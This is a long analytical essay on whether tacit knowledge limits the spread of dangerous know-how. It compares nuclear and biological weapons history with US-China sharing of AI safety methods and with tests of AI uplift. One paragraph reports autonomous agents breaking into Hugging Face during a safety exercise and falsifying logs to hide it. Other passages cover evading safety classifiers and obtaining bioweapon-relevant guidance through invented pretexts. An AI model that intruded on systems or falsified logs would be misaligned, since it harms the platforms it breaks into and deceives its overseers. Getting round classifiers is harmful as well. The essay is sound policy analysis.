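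In Ding's nuclear cases, the need for skill and the danger to secrets rose together, because the later PALs sat deep inside the weapon. In AI, a method can require little skill and still expose secrets, or the reverse. A trained classifier is easy to run but contains much that would help an attacker. Grading a model's answers for political bias takes practice, but it exposes little that a government would guard. Regular contact between specialists does not make a list of a classifier's weak points any less useful to an attacker who obtains it. For methods that carry this risk, each side probably does better to build its own version, as the Russian specialists did with their monitoring system, and exchange only standards and some test results.

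### A permissive action link for AI?

A RAND commentary offers the PAL as a precedent, since the United States may again want, in its own interest, to make a competitor safer, but it does not propose an equivalent device for AI models. The nearest equivalent would probably be to encrypt a model's weights and have a tamper-resistant chip release the key only to someone authorized to run the model. Researchers have proposed security hardware of roughly this kind. The concept can be explained briefly, so a government could announce it as freely as McNaughton announced the coded lock.

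Such a lock would protect AI models less than the PAL protected nuclear weapons. A stolen warhead is still locked, and the thief has only one to experiment on. A computer has to decrypt a model's weights to run it, and a thief who copies the decrypted weights has an unlocked model and can copy it as often as they like.

A lock also stops only unauthorized people. In 2026 nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to the American broadcaster VOA. OpenAI was entitled to run those agents, so requiring a code would not have prevented the attack. A safeguard more like an environmental sensing device might have prevented it by stopping the agents once their surroundings no longer matched the exercise. Such a device would have to distinguish normal work from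 every kind of accident, the same requirement that made the nuclear version so hard to share.

A rival who receives a finished classifier can run it at once, whereas an engineer who heard about the coded lock still had to build one. But an attacker who obtained a copy could practise on it in private, and a government cannot take back a file it has shared. Suppose one disguised request in 10,000 gets past the classifier, and each attempt is independent. If a company closes an account after five attempts, its user has about one chance in 2,000 of getting a request through. An attacker with a private copy can make 10,000 attempts unnoticed and has a 63 per cent chance that at least one will work. A disguise that succeeds will also work against any service that runs the same classifier.

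Governments also have less control over AI knowledge than they had over nuclear secrets. The American government could tell the Soviet Union about permissive action links because it owned both the weapons and the secret. Companies hold much of the knowledge of how to test and guard advanced AI models, and they compete with one another and with foreign rivals. Before officials can exchange testing practices with another country, they have to persuade companies to supply them.

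Much knowledge also crosses borders without any official deciding that it should. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries. Since 2017, American AI safety researchers have written more papers with Chinese colleagues than with those of any other foreign country, although most of their papers have no foreign co-authors. Some of this exchange has helped both countries. In 2015, for example, a team at Microsoft's research lab in China introduced deep residual networks, a design that greatly advanced AI everywhere. Nuclear weapons designers never had this kind of open literature, so a general concept in AI safety is much more likely to have reached a rival already than one in nuclear weapons design.

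The nuclear comparison is weakest where a safety method also makes AI more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Developers use it to make models safer, but it also improves the models' performance, and RAND notes that developers can use it to teach a model Communist Party ideology as easily as respect for freedom. Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a model, partly so that developers can show it is safe. In a few cases their discoveries have inspired more efficient designs, which help developers who have little hardware, including Chinese companies subject to American export controls.

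### The case against sharing with a rival

Safety and capability overlap so much that an American official can't be sure of helping China with only one of them. The usual reply is that Chinese researchers are highly skilled and will discover most of the same techniques anyway. RAND accepts that this is partly true but answers that even a few months' lead could be valuable, especially if progress at the leading laboratories speeds up greatly.

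An opponent of sharing could also argue that if Chinese researchers are about to discover a safety method themselves, the United States gains only a few months of greater safety by telling them. If they aren't, the method may be giving the United States a real advantage. Either way, sharing can't be undone, while a government that refuses can reconsider the next year.

Sharing safety knowledge could also be dangerous if it succeeds, because people will trust a more reliable system with more tasks, including military ones. RAND compares this to a driver who may drive faster after getting better seatbelts and brakes. China might become a stronger military competitor, or its forces might start a crisis by relying on systems that were safer than before but still not safe enough. This resembles Feaver's objection to sharing PALs, but it is stronger for AI because the same improvement may both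 make the system better and make people more willing to use it.

A visit by testers also gives a rival state that wants to steal technology the access it lacks. In the spring of 2026 the White House accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in the AI talks, said in November that keeping the lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Americans who remember the controversy of 1999 would expect any theft to end the cooperation, whether or not the visits had caused it.

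The case for withholding safety knowledge from China is convincing for elicitation techniques, working classifiers and the details of weight protection. It is much weaker for incident definitions and broadly worded thresholds, from which a rival would learn almost nothing about building AI. People who argue that withholding protects a lead of a few months also tend to overlook a risk. If progress is so fast that a few months make a large difference to military power, then it could be equally dangerous for China to run powerful systems for a few months without a known safeguard, and some accidents would harm other countries too.

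RAND advises avoiding technical subjects and discussing risk management and incident reporting instead. Bucknall and colleagues go somewhat further, since research on verification is technical. RAND also wants American and Chinese experts to get to know one another now, in case closer cooperation becomes necessary. Its two recommendations are in slight tension, because experts who discuss only reporting rules will learn whom to contact but may not learn how the other side tests a model or whether its results can be trusted. The Los Alamos programme with China ended while it was still covering the safer subjects.

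### When a leader can gain by sharing

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary working paper, analyses a bargain in which the leader in a technology race shares some of its discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology. Most of the case against sharing assumes that the leader gets nothing in return.

In the model, two players do research over many periods without knowing in advance how long a discovery will take. Each player accumulates knowledge, can share it in any period, and earns something from small advances. The first to reach a major milestone, such as an AI system that transforms the economy, gets a large reward, and the other suffers a loss. Some new technologies turn out to harm both players, whoever introduces them.

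The size of the gap between the leader and the laggard affects whether they can avoid a race. If small advances bring little benefit, the leader can persuade the laggard not to compete, provided the laggard is far enough behind. If small advances are more valuable and the final prize is large, the laggard must be close enough to force the leader to make a deal. In some conditions, a deal works only when the gap is neither too small nor too large.

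A much simpler example, with invented numbers, shows how a medium-sized gap can help. The prize is worth 100, and the laggard earns enough from ordinary products to keep researching however far behind it is. If the laggard gives up the race, it loses the value of its chance of winning, and the leader gains the same amount. Sharing costs the leader 20.

| Gap | Laggard's chance of winning | Value of that chance | Value of the leader's discoveries to the laggard | Result |
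|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 45% | 45 | 10 | The laggard refuses |
| Middling | 25% | 25 | 30 | Both accept |
| Wide | 5% | 5 | 60 | The leader makes no offer |

The leader has too little knowledge that the laggard lacks when the gap between them is narrow. If the gap is wide, the laggard would gladly accept, but the leader would give up 20 to remove a threat worth only 5.

Stafford and Trager argue that sharing knowledge with the laggard can keep it out of the race in cases where paying it to stay out would fail. The leader would have no reason to keep paying once the laggard was too far behind to catch up, and the laggard would foresee this and refuse. If the leader instead made a single large payment at the start, the laggard could take the money and keep racing. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to re-enter the race if the leader stops sharing, so both have a continuing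 reason to keep the bargain. Stafford and Trager find that sharing can work even when neither side can perfectly check what the other is doing. It also saves both sides from making the same discoveries twice and lets the laggard avoid the leader's mistakes.

Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that give up nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear energy. About 40 countries are able to build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so. Stafford and Trager attribute this in part to civilian assistance and to the protection that some states get from nuclear-armed allies. Other researchers worry that the same assistance helped spread weapons technology, and there is a similar objection to sharing AI safety methods.

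In the model, the leader gives the laggard technology it wants in return for restraint, which differs from most proposals for sharing AI safety knowledge. Giving a rival a safety method without asking for anything is closer to the disclosure of PALs to the Soviet Union. Stafford and Trager do not model spending on safety, although they expect that a laggard's withdrawal would reduce the pressure to cut corners. They also assume that both sides can measure a unit of research, but suggest that a real agreement might instead require the leader to hand over everything it had found up to a certain date, which an American AI company seems very unlikely to accept.

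### Where the United States and China stand

Washington has not proposed such a trade either. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports that in May 2026 Bessent doubted there would be any AI talks if China were ahead, and said the United States would put its own best practices and values into the result and take them to the world. He was describing a leader that sets the rules without compensating the laggard for its restraint.

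The US and Chinese governments began to cooperate modestly on AI in 2024. Their officials held a dialogue in Geneva in May, and in November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Little further cooperation followed until May 2026, when President Trump met Xi in Beijing and they agreed to start a new dialogue between their governments.

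They settled its form in September, during Xi's state visit to Washington. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), an announcement by China's state news agency, says that the two countries will exchange views on AI risks and benefits, hold the next round in November, and set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the White House fact sheet had much the same contents but used Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence", and said that both sides had agreed to the term. The Chinese foreign ministry's text, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, uses "AI".

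The September agreement left unclear what counts as an incident and what each side must tell the other. Bessent had said a few days earlier that he wanted the two sides to agree on the leading dangers, such as uncontrollable agents and criminals or terrorists with cyber skills. Experts who spoke to VOA offered different tests for an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought an AI agent that entered websites in either country without permission would probably count. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closed a hospital. The Hugging Face attack would meet Triolo's test but perhaps not Chan's.

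Triolo also pointed out that each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the channel would probably need technical staff. The dialogue began with trade negotiators. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent lead it and held a first session in September, according to China's Commerce Ministry, as reported in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Two senior officials can agree on a definition, but they could not teach each other how to test a model.

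In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and to discuss how to keep human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He did not specify what he meant by "best practices". The phrase could mean when a company should test a model and who may stop its release, which officials can discuss in general terms. It could also mean how to get a model to reveal a dangerous ability, which would require specialists and carry most of the risks that Bucknall and colleagues describe.

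On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. At the meeting, Xi called for closer communication and coordination on AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

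Trump, who had previously resisted regulation, announced the next day that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, but that agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. It was unclear in late November whether the two sides had exchanged any testing practices.

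So far, a shortage of tacit knowledge does not explain the slow progress. The governments have not yet published a definition of an incident, even though writing one takes less skill and reveals fewer secrets than anything else in the table. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may be near the most the relationship allows, because China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

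## How far has tacit knowledge held back weapons programmes?

The harm a leaked detail does depends on what else its reader needs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weapons project needs a sound design, the right materials and people who can turn them into a weapon. A small group has a 50 per cent chance of getting the design right without help, a 10 per cent chance of getting the materials and a 20 per cent chance of finding the people, so its chance of success is 1 per cent. A state has the same chance of getting the design right but a 90 per cent chance of meeting each of the other two needs, so its chance of success is about 40 per cent. A leak that gave both a perfect design would double their chances, raising the group's by one percentage point to 2 per cent and the state's by about 40 points to 81 per cent.

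Anyone deciding whether to guard a design therefore has to guess how hard the rest of the work is. If tacit knowledge is a strong barrier, most people who read a leaked design will get stuck, but if the barrier is weak, the design may be all they were missing.

### Copying a bomb from documents

In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb that the United States later dropped on Nagasaki. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe, and Stalin gave their work top priority. In their 1995 newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Mackenzie and Spinardi point out that copying the bomb still took the Soviets four years, slightly longer than the Americans had spent on the original.

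MacKenzie and Spinardi make their full argument in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), which is also a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet designers, chose to copy the American bomb because a proven design seemed safer than his own. An official asked why he needed as many as 70 people, but he ended up needing many times that number. Khariton later said that his scientists had to repeat all the American calculations and experiments, although the stolen papers gave them the confidence to pursue fewer approaches at once.

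Besides documents, Britain had more than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, and some of them wrote a manual from memory, hoping to avoid repeating the laboratory's work. In 1944 British planners had expected a post-war research establishment of fewer than 400 people to handle both reactors and weapons. By 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them working on weapons. Copying the Los Alamos bomb took five years, and the result differed significantly from the original.

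| Programme | Work began | First atomic test | Years | Significant contact with an earlier successful team? | Did it start by copying? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | Yes |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | No evidence of it |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 | No | No evidence of it |

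The dates in the table are only a rough test of whether documents were enough. If they were, the later programmes should have been quicker than the first, but the dates cover the production of nuclear material as well as the design of the bomb, and MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that nobody can tell how long the design alone would have taken. Britain was also short of money, and other government bodies were slow to release skilled staff. Some of the knowledge Britain lacked was explicit. The British had to leave their written records in America, so they repeated experiments whose numerical results they could otherwise have looked up.

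The Livermore laboratory, which the United States founded in 1952 as a rival to Los Alamos, had access to those records, but its first two bombs failed in 1953. Dennis treats this as a sign that well-trained people with all the documents can still lack the necessary skill. The example is weakened by Livermore's deliberate choice to try something new rather than copy Los Alamos. By contrast, the first test in every foreign programme seems to have succeeded, although teams without contact with earlier designers took years to reach that point. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that these successes count against the strongest version of their view.

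### What the designers could not write down

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed weapons designers at Los Alamos and Livermore. By the late 1980s designing a warhead had become fairly routine, and designers simulated explosions with programs of up to a million lines. But the designers said that even these programs did not contain everything a newcomer had to know. One said that they accounted for 95 per cent of the physics at best and sometimes only half. A prediction counted as "pretty good" if the measured explosion came within 25 per cent of it.

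Weapons designers relied on judgement to decide when to trust a computer program and which small changes to a weapon would matter. They learned this judgement by working beside senior colleagues. A physicist from a related field took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully trained. One interviewee thought the country had about fifty good designers, down from a peak of eighty around 1976. Another had tried to put everything he knew into a secret textbook but gave up.

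The factories depended on the same designers. When workers found a nick or scratch on a component, they sent a report to the laboratory, where a designer decided whether it mattered. Livermore's designers handled 150 to 200 of these reports a month for each type of weapon.

Some of the designers had a reason to stress their own judgement, because they opposed a ban on nuclear tests and said they needed the tests to develop that judgement. MacKenzie and Spinardi noticed this, but found that the few laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of judgement. The computer specialists did not deny it either, though they might have liked to claim that their programs were sufficient.

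A more serious difficulty is that these designers had spent their careers on compact, efficient weapons that a slight change could ruin. A large, crude bomb tolerates more error. A government that would settle for one needs much less of the designers' skill, so the interviews are poor evidence about what a country's first weapon requires.

### Could the skill disappear?

MacKenzie and Spinardi thought this gave hope for disarmament. Textbooks would survive any treaty, but judgement is lost when the people who have it die without training successors. After a long enough break, even a government with complete records would have to reinvent part of the bomb. They compared the need for tacit knowledge to friction, because it slows the work and gives other countries more time to notice it. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, takes up this idea and lists the loss of tacit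 knowledge among the changes that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

MacKenzie and Spinardi did not claim that the loss would be complete. Everyone would still know that a bomb is possible, and civilian nuclear power teaches many of the relevant skills. Most programmes treated their first bomb as a step towards a sophisticated arsenal, but a government in a hurry might take short cuts, as South Africa did to some extent. They could not rule out that someone with nuclear material might build a crude device fairly quickly.

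The United States later lost many of its experienced designers. Slate's *When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing* reports that in 2005 Linton Brooks, then head of the nuclear weapons agency, said those still at the laboratories who had taken a weapon from concept to deployment "could all be carried in one bus". The laboratories responded by training new people. The Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works* describes their use of powerful computers and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, and reports that senior managers still think the weapons' reliability depends on expert judgement.

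So skill fades, and a government that wants to keep it has to pay for it. No one yet knows whether a country that has built nuclear weapons could forget how to make them. South Africa is the closest to a test case because it dismantled its weapons in the early 1990s, but it has not tried to rebuild them.

### Biological programmes

Many specialists have assumed that biological weapons are easier to make, pointing out that new techniques have simplified difficult experiments and that dangerous organisms exist in nature. In 2008 an American commission predicted an attack, most likely a biological one, by 2013, but that year passed without a mass-casualty biological attack. In *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*, Adalja (2015) says he has often made the same arguments in lectures, but adds, crediting a book by Kathleen Vogel, that making such a weapon takes a lot of tacit knowledge.

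In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) compares state programmes with smaller efforts, including one by a terrorist group. In her book of the same name (2014), she says the American programme, which ran from the Second World War until President Nixon ended it in 1969, made scientific progress but failed operationally. She attributes the failure of the Soviet programme, which employed tens of thousands of people, to poor integration. She concludes that biological weapons are difficult, slow and expensive to develop and that results rarely meet expectations, however much a government spends.

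The same obstacles affected South Africa's programme and Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect with money and trained scientists. Aum tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s, but its attempts are not known to have killed anyone. Its notorious 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway used a chemical weapon.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that secrecy makes weapons harder to build because it restricts the spread of knowledge within a programme. A terrorist cell can't telephone another laboratory when its apparatus fails, as Collins's laser builders could, and a secret state programme may forbid its own departments to talk to one another. If she is right, hiding a programme from foreign intelligence also makes it less likely to work.

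Her explanation gives as much weight to organisation and management as to skill. A badly run programme can fail even if its scientists know exactly what to do. What counts as failure also depends on who wants the weapon. An army wants one that it can store for years and rely on in battle, whereas a terrorist may be satisfied with something far less reliable. The American programme's operational failure is therefore weak evidence about whether a small group could carry out a crude attack. Aum is more relevant, but it is only one group.

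### The Nth Country Experiment

Livermore had tested part of the nuclear question directly in the 1960s. American officials worried about which countries might get the bomb next, which they called the "Nth country" problem. In the spring of 1964 the laboratory asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon using only public sources. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. The National Security Archive (2025), an American research group, has published what the government has declassified about the project.

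The physicists could use Livermore's computers and ask for unclassified technical help, but had to avoid secret information. They communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, so that facial expressions would not give anything away. The laboratory had planned for the work to take one year, but it took nearly three. Dobson and Selden finished their final draft in December 1966, and the following April the laboratory gave the design a "hypothetical test".

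They learned the result only after presenting their work, when James Frank, an experienced Livermore designer, told them that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of about the same order as the Hiroshima explosion. The report apparently contained enough engineering detail for a machine shop to make the device.

This result seriously weakens the idea that newcomers can design a basic bomb only by learning from people who have already done it. Dobson and Selden believed they had two advantages over the scientists at wartime Los Alamos. They knew a bomb was possible and could read two decades of published research. The laboratory counted the project as about three person-years of work, so a capable country that obtained a basic design might save only that much. Any further benefit would come from confidence that the design had worked.

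Not every country has three physicists as able as these. Frank suggested that not just any three would have succeeded, because Livermore selected its staff strictly and these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. They also worked inside a weapons laboratory, and they reported possible security leaks there and in the published literature. Censors removed the details, so outsiders cannot judge how much any leaks helped. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in *Weekly Document 8 Reexamining the Nth Country Experiment* (2012), is more sceptical about such inexperienced designers, though he calls his doubts a hunch. He thinks three physicists with more experience and some knowledge of engineering and chemistry might have had a better chance.

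Experienced bomb designers assessed the design, and a real Nth country would not have had such people. Its physicists might have produced the same drawings, but its government would have had to decide whether to trust the design without their assessment.

Most importantly, nobody built anything. The report assumed that the country had factories, workshops and somewhere to test components. It estimated that the plants for producing the nuclear material would cost $60 million at the prices of the time and another $10 million a year to run, partly to pay several hundred people. Los Alamos had also found production and engineering harder than physics. In 1942 its future director, Robert Oppenheimer, thought that three experienced theorists and perhaps three younger ones could solve the bomb's theoretical problems. Within three years the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, many of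 them doing engineering that the physicists had underestimated.

MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument is therefore more compatible with the result of the Nth Country Experiment than it seems. Three talented people could design a crude bomb using library sources, but making one, or designing a much better one, took a large organisation whose members learned by doing the work.

### Brent and McKelvey's challenge

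In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a 2025 RAND paper, Brent and McKelvey argue that specialists should stop presuming that making biological weapons requires tacit knowledge. They believe AI companies have underestimated the danger from their models, partly because the companies rely on this presumption and partly because their tests are poor.

Part of the argument depends on the definition of tacit knowledge. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, defines it as know-how that people cannot easily put into words, so it stops being tacit once somebody does. The commentary then divides what others call tacit knowledge into smaller abilities and argues that an AI model might be able to describe each of them. This approach works well for what Collins calls relational knowledge but is less convincing for bodily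 skills such as cycling.

Brent and McKelvey's main historical example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian ultranationalist who built a bomb in 2011. He had no scientific training and relied heavily on the internet. Working alone, he planned the attack, got what he needed and made a device that exploded. He also kept notes, partly as a record and partly to teach others. Brent and McKelvey consider what he did more complex than the laboratory work of handling animal viruses.

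Breivik's case is strong evidence that a determined person can succeed without a teacher, but it does not show that tacit knowledge was unnecessary. His notes show that following written instructions was not enough, and that he repeatedly had to deal with unexpected problems and choose between alternatives. He seems to have acquired the skill by practising, as the Soviet designers did on a much larger scale. He still succeeded, so his case offers little reassurance that a lack of skill will stop an attacker.

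Brent and McKelvey chose one man who succeeded. Estimating how often someone like him would succeed also requires knowing how many people tried something similar and gave up, injured themselves or were arrested, and nobody has a good count. The comparison with virus work is their own judgement, and a task with fewer steps can still be harder to learn if the worker cannot see what has gone wrong.

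They also questioned three AI models released in 2024: Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The test case was recreating live poliovirus, a task they thought relevant to other viruses. They judged that all three models gave accurate guidance, and that a user could get help by inventing a plausible legitimate purpose. They concluded that models of that generation could already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon.

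These conversations showed that the models could produce the right words, at a time when some developers were saying their models posed little biological risk. They did not show what a beginner could do with those words in a laboratory. Testing that takes a controlled trial with people. All three models are now old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

Brent and McKelvey recommend testing models on everything a weapon-maker would need to do, not only on factual questions, and say that other restrictions may also be necessary. In a preliminary version of their paper, *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* (June 2025), they warned that it might already be too late for better tests to make a meaningful difference. Even if their conclusion is wrong, a company that calls a model safe because weapons require tacit knowledge is relying on a claim about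 people, which it cannot confirm by testing what the model knows.

### Failures with several causes

Iraq's nuclear programme is often cited as proof that money cannot replace skill. It began in the mid-1970s, and its staff collected the published literature and bought computers and specialised equipment from companies in several Western countries. After the 1991 Gulf War, international inspectors found at least five designs, each better than the last, but no finished bomb. One inspector suggested that the bomb might be unsafe if dropped. MacKenzie and Spinardi quote a description of the lack of skilled people as the programme's "nuclear Achilles heel".

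But Israel had bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, which probably forced the programme onto a harder route to nuclear material. Foreign governments had also intercepted some of the programme's purchases, and Iraq then lost a war. Each of these delayed the bomb, but nobody can say by how much. The same problem affects nearly every failed programme, biological or nuclear, because a government that lacks skilled people is often short of other things as well.

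Iran's experience shows how a skill gap can delay a programme without stopping it. When its engineers began making centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, they had the materials and plenty of information, but many of the machines destroyed themselves because technicians made a small mistake in handling the parts. Someone who had done the job before could have explained the mistake in a sentence. The engineers instead found it by trial and error, and Carrigan estimates that they lost some machines and probably a few weeks.

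Carrigan also finds that successful nuclear states almost never hire foreign weapons scientists. They educate their own and send some to learn at civilian laboratories abroad. Five heads of South African laboratories had trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. A government with time and universities can therefore legally acquire much of the tacit knowledge it needs, in fields that nobody wants to close.

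A small buyer such as Libya has fewer options. The Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan apparently promised Libya a complete system for producing nuclear weapons. Dennis wonders who in Libya could have used it, and thinks the country would have depended on its supplier for every skill. He concludes that, in general, a lack of tacit knowledge is a "show slower" rather than a "show stopper", which fits the nuclear record well.

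### Successes nobody sees, and skills anyone can buy

Historians can study the programmes that governments abandoned, lost in a war or failed to hide. Nuclear tests are hard to conceal, so the list of nuclear successes is probably nearly complete. A biological programme could succeed and leave no public trace if its government never used the weapon, so the known biological cases may make success look rarer than it is. Groups that quietly gave up after a few months also leave no trace, and their absence from the record would make success look more common than it is.

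The evidence from biological weapons programmes is also old. Since the American programme ended, scientists have published many more methods, and companies have turned some difficult laboratory work, such as PCR, into kits and machines. Other companies make DNA to order or run experiments under contract, so a customer can pay for work that would once have taken them years to learn.

MacKenzie and Spinardi had already noted that later nuclear programmes could buy equipment that Los Alamos had had to invent. Iraq struggled because the machines still needed skilled operators. A contract service removes the need for a skilled operator at one step, although the customer still has to know what to order and be able to tell whether the result is right. It also involves an outsider who can ask questions, refuse the order or call the police.

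These changes matter to anyone deciding whether to release a technical detail, because the detail cannot be withdrawn if the barrier later falls. A reviewer might correctly judge that hardly anyone has the skill to use a detail, but it may become useful to many more people if a company later starts selling a machine or service that does the difficult part.

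## Can AI models supply the missing tacit knowledge?

A newcomer who gets stuck in a laboratory usually asks someone who has done the work before. If an AI model could answer instead, the newcomer might need neither an experienced colleague nor a machine that does the difficult part. Brent and McKelvey judged from conversations with models released in 2024 that models could already guide a motivated person. Researchers have since looked for better evidence by asking models questions that only experienced people should be able to answer, and by running trials comparing novices who have a model with novices who have the internet alone. They call the difference in performance between the two groups uplift.

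### Questions for insiders

Testing a model for unpublished know-how requires someone to write that know-how down first. OpenAI did this with Gryphon Scientific, a firm that has worked with dangerous biological agents for national security purposes. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the resulting multiple-choice test. An outsider could answer some of the questions only by tracking down a paper's authors or knowing people in the field. Others concern faults that only someone who has tried the procedure would recognise. OpenAI has not published the questions, so they should not be in a model's training data.

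For comparison, the card reports that an expert at the 80th percentile scored 63 per cent, while the experts' most common answers, taken together, scored 80 per cent. The difference gives a rough idea of how much even a good specialist gains from asking colleagues.

For a second test, TroubleshootingBench, scientists with PhDs wrote out 52 procedures they had used themselves. They had to substantially change several steps of any published procedure. They then introduced realistic mistakes, described how the experiment failed, and asked what had gone wrong. The model writes its own answers, which a grader marks, instead of choosing from a list of options.

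The Virology Capabilities Test, from the non-profit SecureBio, also has questions, some with a picture, about experiments that have gone wrong. Each question lists four to ten statements, and test-takers must select every true statement and no false ones to get it right. A random guess has a one in 16 chance of being right with four statements and about one in 1,000 with ten. The 36 virologists who took the test averaged 22.1 per cent.

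OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) gives scores on all three tests for the company's most capable released model. The table also includes ProtocolQA, a test about mistakes in published procedures.

| Test | Questions | Expert score OpenAI uses as its threshold | Astra's score | Astra's score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
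| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |

OpenAI trains its models to refuse some dangerous questions, which makes the scores hard to interpret. On the first test, Astra apparently answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly and refused or sidestepped another 16, which gives it a score of 86 per cent on the 44 it fully answered. With so few questions, the standard error is about five points, so this score is not clearly higher than the experts' combined 80 per cent. It is higher than the 63 per cent of a strong individual expert, unless the refused questions were much harder than the rest. OpenAI thinks this test and TroubleshootingBench may have become too easy to be useful and is considering retiring both.

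All-or-nothing marking also exaggerates the gap between Astra and the virologists. If every question had six statements and each judgement were independent, someone who judged 78 per cent of statements correctly would score about 22 per cent on the test, and someone who judged 91 per cent correctly would score about 57 per cent. Astra's lead is real, but it may reflect a moderate advantage on each statement.

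Surprisingly, Astra did worst relative to the experts on the published procedures. It scored 41 per cent on these, about the same as the median expert, but easily beat the 80th percentile on the unpublished procedures. One test may be marked more strictly than the other. Even so, the results give little support to the assumption that a model cannot supply a detail that nobody has published. It may be able to infer the detail from general principles or from scattered remarks in the literature.

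These tests cover only know-how that an expert managed to put into words, most of which Collins would call relational. The expert who writes a troubleshooting question also does part of the novice's work by choosing which facts about the failed experiment to mention, since a novice at the bench has to notice those facts first. The Glasgow physicists, for example, could have described their sapphire experiment in detail without thinking to mention that the thread was long.

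OpenAI treats Astra as able to give novices meaningful help creating known biological or chemical threats, but calls this a precaution and says laboratory trials may change its conclusion.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports what was then the largest public trial of this kind. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks' practical experience of the main techniques. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

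The participants worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus that researchers use to carry genes, and measuring RNA. Growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus made up the core sequence, a stand-in for making a virus from its genetic code.

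The design removed nearly all the contact through which people usually learn such work. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to find the right materials in an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could read internet forums but not post questions, and the staff taught them only safety. The people judging the results did not know which group a sample came from.

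Four people with AI models (5.2 per cent) and five with the internet alone (6.6 per cent) completed the core sequence. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group had no such advantage in assembling DNA. Its members placed orders sooner but were no more likely to order the right items, because the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials.

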